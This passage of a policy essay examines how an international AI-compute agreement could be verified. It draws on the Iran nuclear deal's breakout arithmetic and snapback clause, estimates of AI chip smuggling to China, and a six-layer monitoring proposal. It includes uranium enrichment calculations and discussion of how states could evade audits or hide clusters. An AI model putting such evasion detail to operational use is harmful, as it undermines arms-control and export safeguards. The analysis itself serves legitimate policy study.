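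Measurement errors matter most at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, is in doubt. A small percentage error in a census of AI chips would cause the same problem.

The time limits for detection are also loose for the most dangerous materials. A state that has prepared everything else could turn highly enriched uranium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, while inspectors may take a month to notice that the metal is missing. An agreement that must also leave time for a response has to keep such material out of the country, as the Iran deal tried to do.

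### A deal built around a year's warning

Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from economic sanctions. In the debate over the deal, "breakout time" meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build it. The US government estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months, and wanted it to be at least a year.

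Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Centrifuges enrich uranium, or raise that share, by spinning it as a gas. The text that the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment at its Natanz plant for ten years, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level. It also had to store more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

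The 300 kg of gas would contain about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb requires. To see what the limits did to breakout time, one needs the standard formula for the work of enrichment:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x/(1 − x)].

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. The result is in separative work units. A significant quantity at 90% takes about 5,400 units if Iran starts from natural uranium, about 1,500 if it starts from 3.67%, and about 90 if it starts from 60%. These figures assume that the waste contains 0.3%, 0.7% and 3.67% uranium-235 respectively. Low enrichment takes most of the work because it removes most of the uranium-238. For each atom of uranium-235, natural uranium has about 140 uranium atoms in total, uranium at 3.67% has 27, and weapons-grade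 uranium has just over one.

If an IR-1 performs about 0.9 units a year, breakout times are roughly as follows.

| Starting material | 10,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 7 months | 14 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 6 months | 12 months |
| As much gas at 3.67% as needed | 2 months | 4 months |
| Enough uranium at 60% | 4 days | 1 week |

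Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and a large stock of low-enriched uranium, which corresponds to the two months of warning time in the table. The deal raised the warning time to twelve months. Cutting the centrifuges alone would have raised it to only four months, and cutting the uranium stock alone to only six.

By the same arithmetic, holding 10% more gas than the deal allowed would have cut Iran's breakout time by about a week, and running 10% more centrifuges would have cut it by about a month. A government with a year's warning could tolerate either breach if it noticed and the excess did not grow. But about 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60% would have cut that year to a week. A uniform tolerance of 10% would therefore have made little sense. The same is true of a limit on AI training, and the parties should judge each breach by how much it shortens their warning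 time.

Warning time is useful only if there is monitoring to detect a breach. Iran agreed to a long-term presence of inspectors, instruments that continuously measured enrichment, and electronic seals. It had run a secret nuclear programme before, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues. The deal therefore also required monitoring of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25, so Iran would have needed a secret supply of both to run a hidden enrichment plant.

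The deal set a deadline for access to suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. Once the IAEA asked for access, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a joint commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. The commission needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not have blocked a visit even by voting together.

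Critics objected that Iran could clean out a building in 24 days. This was a fair concern about work that leaves little trace, such as computer modeling of a warhead. It was weaker for enrichment, since uranium particles are hard to remove and 24 days is a small part of a year's warning. A 24-day deadline would be much too slow for a limit on AI training, because 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

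### The heavy-water overruns of 2016

Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such a reactor can make plutonium for weapons. The deal barred Iran from accumulating heavy water and required it to offer for export anything above its needs, which an annex estimated at 130 tonnes. In February 2016, a month after the deal took effect, inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes, 0.7% over the estimate. In November they measured 130.1 tonnes, less than 0.1% over.

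Iran shipped heavy water abroad after it first exceeded the deal's limit on its stockpile. After the second breach, the head of the IAEA expressed concern, and within weeks Iran sent 11 tonnes to Oman, about a hundred times the excess. No party restored sanctions in response to either breach.

Neither overrun brought Iran closer to a bomb. Iran had already removed the core of its heavy-water reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete, so it had no reactor that could use the extra heavy water. Iran also argued that the 130 tonnes was an estimate rather than a ceiling, the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes thought consultation should resolve. Critics of the deal worried that Iran was testing how much it could get away with, and the second overrun gave that worry some support. But inspectors measured the excess to within a tenth of a tonne and Iran removed it quickly, so the other parties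 risked very little by relying on consultation.

### Snapback: sanctions that a veto could not stop

A serious breach called for a stronger response, and the obvious one was to bring back UN sanctions. Ordinarily the Security Council would have had to vote for them, and Russia or China, as permanent members, could have vetoed the resolution. The negotiators got round this by having the Council vote on whether to *keep* the relief from sanctions. The full text of the clause is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It worked like this:

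1. A party with a complaint first took it to the joint commission, and could then go to the foreign ministers or an advisory board. This took about five weeks.
2. If it was still dissatisfied, it notified the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance".
3. Any Council member could then propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to.
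4. The Council had to vote within 30 days of the notification.
5. If the resolution failed, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again once the 30 days were over, unless the party that complained had reported the problem solved.

A permanent member of the Security Council could veto only the continued sanctions relief, and that veto would bring the sanctions back. The United States, the United Kingdom or France could therefore restore them alone, and Russia and China could not use their votes to prevent it.

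This clause is close to what Buchanan recommended for the punishment dilemma, because the parties chose the response in advance and it took effect unless the Council acted to stop it. But it restored all six resolutions whatever the size of the breach. Iran had declared that it would then consider itself free to stop complying, and nobody would have risked that over a tonne of heavy water.

The clause also protected only one side. If the United States broke the deal and Iran complained to the Council, the harshest possible result of the vote would be sanctions on Iran. Iran's remedy was to reduce its own compliance. The deal records Iran's statement that it would treat new or restored US sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

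### How the deal collapsed

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began to restore American sanctions. The IAEA submitted reports on Iran's implementation in February and May that year (United Nations, 2018). Its inspectors continued to find Iran in compliance after the withdrawal. The Trump administration argued that the limits were too weak and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Other critics doubted that inspectors would find secret nuclear work, according to Wasil and colleagues. None of these objections rested on a breach that inspectors had found.

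Iran kept to the limits for about another year, while European governments tried and largely failed to preserve its trade. From May 2019 it abandoned the limits in steps that it announced beforehand. In July it exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit and the 3.67% enrichment limit. It then began to enrich with more advanced centrifuges, resumed enrichment at its underground Fordow plant in November, and gave up the limit on the number of centrifuges in January 2020. It said it would reverse these steps if it got its sanctions relief back.

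Inspectors were still in the country and reported each breach. In the inspection game's terms, the probability of detection was close to 100%, but the United States had already imposed most of the penalty, so Iran had less to lose by cheating. Iran apparently wanted the breaches to be visible because it was using them to bargain. It may have moved gradually because it still had something to lose, mainly European goodwill and freedom from UN sanctions.

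In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Most Council members replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal, and the attempt failed. Iran went much further in 2021, enriching uranium to 20% in January and to 60% in April. Between those two steps, it ended the extra monitoring that the deal had introduced. In 2022 it removed IAEA cameras. Diplomacy had not brought either country back to full implementation by the end of that year (United Nations, 2022).

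Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives an IAEA estimate that Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% by 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked that day. The United States joined on 22 June, and together the strikes hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran then stopped giving inspectors access to the bombed sites.

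France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, so it failed without a veto. UN sanctions returned at the end of September, about three weeks before the snapback clause would have expired. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. The clause worked as intended, but Iran still did not let the inspectors back in.

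The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. The memorandum soon broke down, and talks were deadlocked at the start of December (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran probably keeps its most highly enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, 2026).

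On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

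The IAEA was supposed to notice the loss of one significant quantity of such material within a month. It has now been unable to check on ten significant quantities for more than seventeen months. This doesn't show that Iran has diverted any, and the IAEA's director general said in October that he had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants. But nobody outside Iran knows how much of the uranium is usable or how many centrifuges survive, so outsiders can no longer calculate Iran's breakout time.

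Supporters of the deal can point out that Iran complied for as long as it got the benefits, and for a year afterwards. Critics can reply that the limits were due to expire, after which Iran could have shortened its breakout time legally. The record doesn't show who is right, because the United States left before the main limits expired. Better monitoring would not have saved the deal, since everyone knew about the 2019 breaches. The United States detected the violations in time, as Nitze's test requires, but did not deny Iran the benefit of them.

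Similarly, a year's warning could make small overruns of a training limit tolerable, but only while each state still has something to lose by cheating. Suppose state A rewards state B's compliance by selling it advanced chips, then stops the sales over an unrelated quarrel. A's inspectors would see as much as before, but A could no longer threaten to stop the sales, which was its main threat against cheating.

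### A significant quantity of computation

An AI agreement would need its own figure for how much hidden activity matters. Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, since a developer does not use them up, so the natural unit is a number of hidden chips. How many the monitors can tolerate depends on how fast they work. If a dangerous system takes D FLOP to train, each hidden chip performs s FLOP per second in practice, and monitors need a time T to find the cluster and stop it, the limit is

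N = D/(s × T).

If D is 10²⁶ FLOP, T is 60 days and the H100s run at 40% utilisation, N is about 49,000 chips. If finding and stopping the cluster takes 180 days instead, N falls to about 16,000.

Better algorithms lower D, and with it the limit. At a threefold improvement each year, the figures change as follows.

| Years after signing | Computation for a dangerous system | Hidden chips that monitors can tolerate (T = 60 days) | Breakout time with 10,000 hidden chips |
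|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 49,000 | 10 months |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16,000 | 3 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,400 | 1 month |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,800 | 11 days |

On these assumptions, state A could tolerate B's ten thousand hidden chips when it signed, but after about seventeen months it no longer could, even if B had added no more. To keep the limit at 49,000 for a year, the monitors would have to cut their 60 days to 20 days.

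The IAEA has not had to revise its plutonium threshold as technology improves. Its significant quantity was 8 kg in 2001 and still 8 kg in its 2022 glossary, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. Better centrifuges do shorten breakout time, so the Iran deal restricted centrifuge research. For ten years Iran could develop only four advanced models, and it could not accumulate enriched uranium while doing so. The AI research restrictions Barnett favours would serve the same purpose, and Baker also suggests updating compute thresholds as algorithms improve.

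Weapons designers also know roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, but nobody knows D. The IAEA's definition still suggests how to choose a figure. It uses the amount at which a weapon cannot be ruled out, which for AI would be the lowest plausible D. If that is 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit at signing is 4,900 chips instead of 49,000.

Lawful models could also shorten breakout time, much as a stock of enriched uranium does. Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, that B may train models with up to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that B can continue training an existing model without losing the benefit of earlier training. Starting from a lawful model, B's ten thousand hidden chips could then produce a dangerous system in one month, rather than the ten months needed from scratch. If the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need more than eight months.

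## Export controls on AI chips: a hardware rule that is partly obeyed

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the best available evidence of how well people obey a rule about AI hardware, but they differ from a treaty because China never agreed to them. Selling the controlled chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

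Under a treaty, B's government would have promised to stop chip smuggling at home, so private smuggling would probably be rarer. Most known smugglers are brokers and companies working for profit, whereas a government that wanted to hide chips would have more money and its own customs officers. The export controls are therefore poor evidence about how a government would cheat. They are better evidence of how easily chips cross borders and how accurately outsiders can count the missing ones.

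### What the rules have allowed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, restricted all chips above a certain performance level in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with them. China imported almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The department restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

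A broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect. The outgoing Biden administration issued this worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that BIS set in January 2026. For example, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and independent US laboratories had to test the chips. BIS later approved nearly 880,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips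 for Chinese tech giants*.

Few of the H200s arrived at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior US official told Congress in July of "minimal exports". Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

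Chinese companies could also rent chips they couldn't buy. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites about 750 H100s as the equivalent.

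At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need almost 11 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore tolerates a stated number of chips rather than a percentage, which is the form a training limit would need. It also adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so a developer could not lawfully avoid it by spreading one run over several sites.

### Estimates of smuggling

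The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed public estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. CNAS drew random values for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and repeated this many times to get a range.

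Epoch AI estimated smuggling up to the end of 2025 in two ways. The first method adds up reported cases of chips being diverted from lawful supply chains, discounts the doubtful ones, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's black market by the volume each handles. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined median was 660,000.

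An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk made an intermediate estimate for 2025, and also wrote about China's total capacity in the newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
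| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These figures support each other less than they seem to, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the 2024 figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

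There is much less direct documentary evidence. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips over about six months, and of 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. The large estimates therefore depend mainly on a few big cases and on assumptions about undetected smuggling. The most important assumption is the share of diverted chips that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if that share is 10% as they do if it is 80%.

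### The cases behind the numbers

Known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nine-tenths of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion total reached the country. No court has yet decided the case.

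The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under US investigation. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. As with missing plutonium, the gap doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them having reached China.

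Smaller American cases involve Hao Global (1,776 H100s), ALX Solutions (about 1,600 H100s) and Janford Realtor (400 older A100s). The Hao Global case ended in a plea deal. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

These cases allow a rough test of whether penalties are large enough to deter smuggling. One smuggler handled about 2,000 chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and resold for $103 million, a gain of up to $53 million. By the inspection-game formula, if the chance of getting caught is 25%, the penalty must be at least three times the gain, or $159 million, to deter smuggling. If the chance is 10%, it must be at least nine times the gain, or $477 million. CNAS thinks that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties above $200 million, which would be enough at 25% but not at 10%. It also notes that smuggling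 American technology to China has rarely led to any penalty. The 25% figure includes cases that only journalists found, so a smuggler's chance of being punished is lower than that.

Discovery has also been slow. Epoch AI notes a long gap in the Supermicro case between BIS's hold on shipments to the front company and the indictment. It adds that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, so smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept. Late discovery improves the count of missing chips, but it may not stop a training run. If computing power per dollar was the same as in the whole case, the $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025 would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months.

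### Did the controls work anyway?

China has much less computing capacity than the United States. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes. Its median estimate of smuggling is equal to about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. If that estimate is right, smuggling increased the capacity China got from other sources by about half, but still left China far below the American level.

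Domestic production hasn't filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's own output would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei lacks the fast memory that AI chips need, and its manufacturing partner cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on machines and memory may therefore have constrained China more than the controls on finished chips, though smugglers have brought in memory too.

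China has still produced capable models despite the controls. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. In August, the German broadcaster DW described China as only a few months behind.

Most of these models probably depended on American hardware. According to CNAS, developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable Chinese models whose training hardware was public by early 2025. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek used them for some of the training. But Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips.

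An eight-month lag is compatible with a large shortage of chips. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, or about sixfold in eight months. That is close to the sevenfold difference in capacity between the two countries. The match may be a coincidence, because one developer's largest run isn't a fixed share of national capacity and Chinese developers can learn from published American work. No one knows how large the lag would have been without the controls.

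An export rule that is only partly obeyed can therefore still help a country that wants to stay ahead. A training limit can tolerate less evasion because it restricts the absolute size of a run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, but at 40% utilisation it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could complete the same run in less than five days if they were all in one place.

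Government decisions in 2026 may have mattered more than smuggling. The 880,000 chips that BIS approved probably provide more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025, and the 600,000 that Beijing held up in Hong Kong provide almost as much. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The controls have lasted because they need only one state's consent, but that state has repeatedly changed its mind about how strict they should be.

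### Location checks, resale records and more investigators

A server at a known site can help verify a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. If the answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, even at the speed of light, so the chip is within 750 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but couldn't speed it up. To fake a nearby location, he would have to extract the key or tamper with the chip in some other way.

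CNAS proposes that BIS require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing more. Under a treaty, A could use similar checks to learn where B's registered chips are, but not whether B is using them for training. B would also have to build the location check into its own chips, since American export rules cannot make Huawei add it.

CNAS suggests tracking chip resales by having sellers notify BIS of each export, re-export and change of ownership. BIS would then know who was responsible for a missing chip and might discover a shortfall like Megaspeed's earlier.

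BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement, which includes following up these records. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases. CNAS recommended raising the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million and paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty. Whistleblowers could be especially useful against the largest schemes, which need many people to buy, repack and ship the servers.

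Congress is close to requiring some of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to countries such as China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

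The chip industry's trade association argued in March that the tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who co-sponsored the act recalls Nvidia representatives telling him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location for US government audits.

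The act may still allow weak checks. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill doesn't require these audits to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. In one of the 2024 cases, an order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch AI still lists those chips as smuggled.

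## The six-layer verification proposal: what monitors could detect

The United States uses export controls to keep chips out of China. Under a training limit, state A would also have to find out what state B does with the chips it already has. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six kinds of monitoring for this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. RAND, an American research institute, released it as a working paper before peer review. Its lead author is the Baker who studied nuclear verification, and the design starts from the IAEA's methods.

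The design covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Smaller jobs could be too small to distinguish from measurement error. At the speed and utilisation assumed so far, 5,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, so the design could suit a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be too coarse for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same chips could reach in six days.

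### Two goals and four subgoals

IAEA inspectors check whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues divide the task in a similar way. B declares which large clusters it owns and what it has run on them. A then tries to establish that the declared computing follows the rules and that no large undeclared computing exists. Each of these goals has two parts:

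- **1A:** B really did the computing that it declared.
- **1B:** The computing that B declared is within the rules.
- **2A:** B's known data centres did nothing large that B left out.
- **2B:** B has no large hidden clusters, including small ones that add up to a large one.

If all four statements are true, B cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. How hard they are to check depends on the rule. Under a training cap, checking 1B is mostly arithmetic, because A can count the operations in a declared run. If the rule required models to be safe, checking 1B would depend on safety tests that researchers are still developing. Under a limit on how many chips each state may own, A would need to check only 2B, but that is probably the hardest of the four.

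### The six layers

Baker and colleagues use "layer" to mean a set of similar methods that could cover all four subgoals without help from the other layers. One layer relies on the AI chips, two rely on devices attached to them, and three rely on people.

**Security features in the chips.** Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of each job, showing which code and data produced which model. To deal with hidden clusters, manufacturers could also build chips that block forbidden jobs. Several companies already sell or plan chips with some of the necessary features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests.

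These features may not withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A might also have to trust chips that B's companies designed and made.

**Network taps** would copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and A would check whether the sample fits the jobs that B declared. Technicians could add taps to existing data centres, but tapping all the traffic between chips would require new hardware beside the chips. As of 2025, nobody had worked out how to confirm from the traffic alone that a cluster had run only the declared job.

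A simpler version would tap only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for this in which neither state has to trust a processor it cannot check. A device computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal what the message contains. A keeps the hashes and B keeps the messages. Later, A picks some hashes at random, and B has to produce the matching messages in a secure facility, where software compares them with B's declarations.

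Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device is meant to stop B from sending the results of a forbidden run out of the building through the cables without A noticing, though it would not directly prevent the run itself.

If a share p of B's records is false and A checks k of them at random, A finds at least one false record with probability

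1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give A a 96% chance of catching B. The number of checks doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles, so checking a very large data centre need not cost much more than checking a small one.

**Power meters and other sensors.** A would measure how much work the chips did, for example from their power consumption, and compare it with the work that B declared. Secure computers would also repeat random parts of B's declared jobs to check that those parts give the claimed results. Companies already make suitable power meters, but the analysis is unfinished. Depending on the job, chips may run at anything from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, and power consumption is only a rough guide to how much work they do.

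If A can account for a data centre's work to within 5%, the work of 500 chips could go unnoticed in a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Those chips would need 16 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. In a data centre with a million H100s, the work of 50,000 chips could go unnoticed, and they would need two months. A sensor on every chip would reduce the error, but covering all the world's data centres would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

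The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering, which all depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. In a whistleblower programme, B would regularly send its AI staff to a building that A's inspectors had secured, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. Staff who lied in interviews might contradict one another. A's intelligence services could look for evidence without B's cooperation. States have long experience with all three methods, and none needs new technology.

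OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, A would have a 94% chance of learning about it. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. B could therefore reduce the risk of exposure by involving fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect that to become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

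### Why the weakest subgoal matters most

If B wants to cheat, it will probably choose the method that A is least likely to discover. Baker and colleagues conclude that a monitoring system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose that A has a 95% chance of discovering a false declaration (1A), a 90% chance of discovering a declared breach (1B) or undeclared work in a known data centre (2A), and a 30% chance of discovering a hidden cluster (2B). B will build the hidden cluster, because a 30% chance of discovery is well below the 50% that deterrence requires at moderate stakes. A would gain nothing by raising its chance of catching undeclared work in known data centres from 90% to 99%.

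Baker and colleagues give two exceptions. B might accept a higher risk of discovery if the safest method costs too much. It might also combine small violations, such as using 4,000 chips in known data centres and 4,000 in hidden ones. A could guard against such combinations by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

The arithmetic is different for several layers that guard the same subgoal, because B has to get past all of them. If each of six layers has an independent 50% chance of revealing a hidden cluster, the chance that at least one does is

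1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98.4%.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they often would not. For example, A might analyse the data from taps and sensors on the same secure computers, so a flaw in those computers would weaken both layers. If B's staff are loyal, whistleblower programmes and interviews will both produce less. Chips that refuse forbidden jobs help only once A has found, by other means, the factories that make chips and any older clusters without such chips. Above all, a smaller violation is harder for every layer to detect because it uses less power and involves fewer people.

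Suppose that 30% of possible violations are so small and well guarded that no layer would detect them, and that each layer has an independent 71% chance of detecting any of the rest. Each layer still has a 50% chance of detecting a violation overall, but the six together have a 70% chance rather than 98.4%. A seventh layer of the same kind would add almost nothing to that 70%.

Links between layers can also help A. To defeat a technical layer, B would need engineers to find weaknesses in the equipment or tamper with it, and any of those engineers might reveal the effort.

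More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent layers has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, an honest B has a 26% chance of setting off at least one. If A acts only when at least two layers raise an alarm, that chance falls to about 3%, but A's chance of detecting a real violation falls from 98.4% to 89%. Baker and colleagues suggest that A should respond in steps to ambiguous evidence. A could first ask B for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely. If doubts remained, A could ask for more access than the agreement normally allows or, in an extreme case, demand that B switch off some clusters during the investigation.

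### Why hidden chips are the hardest to police

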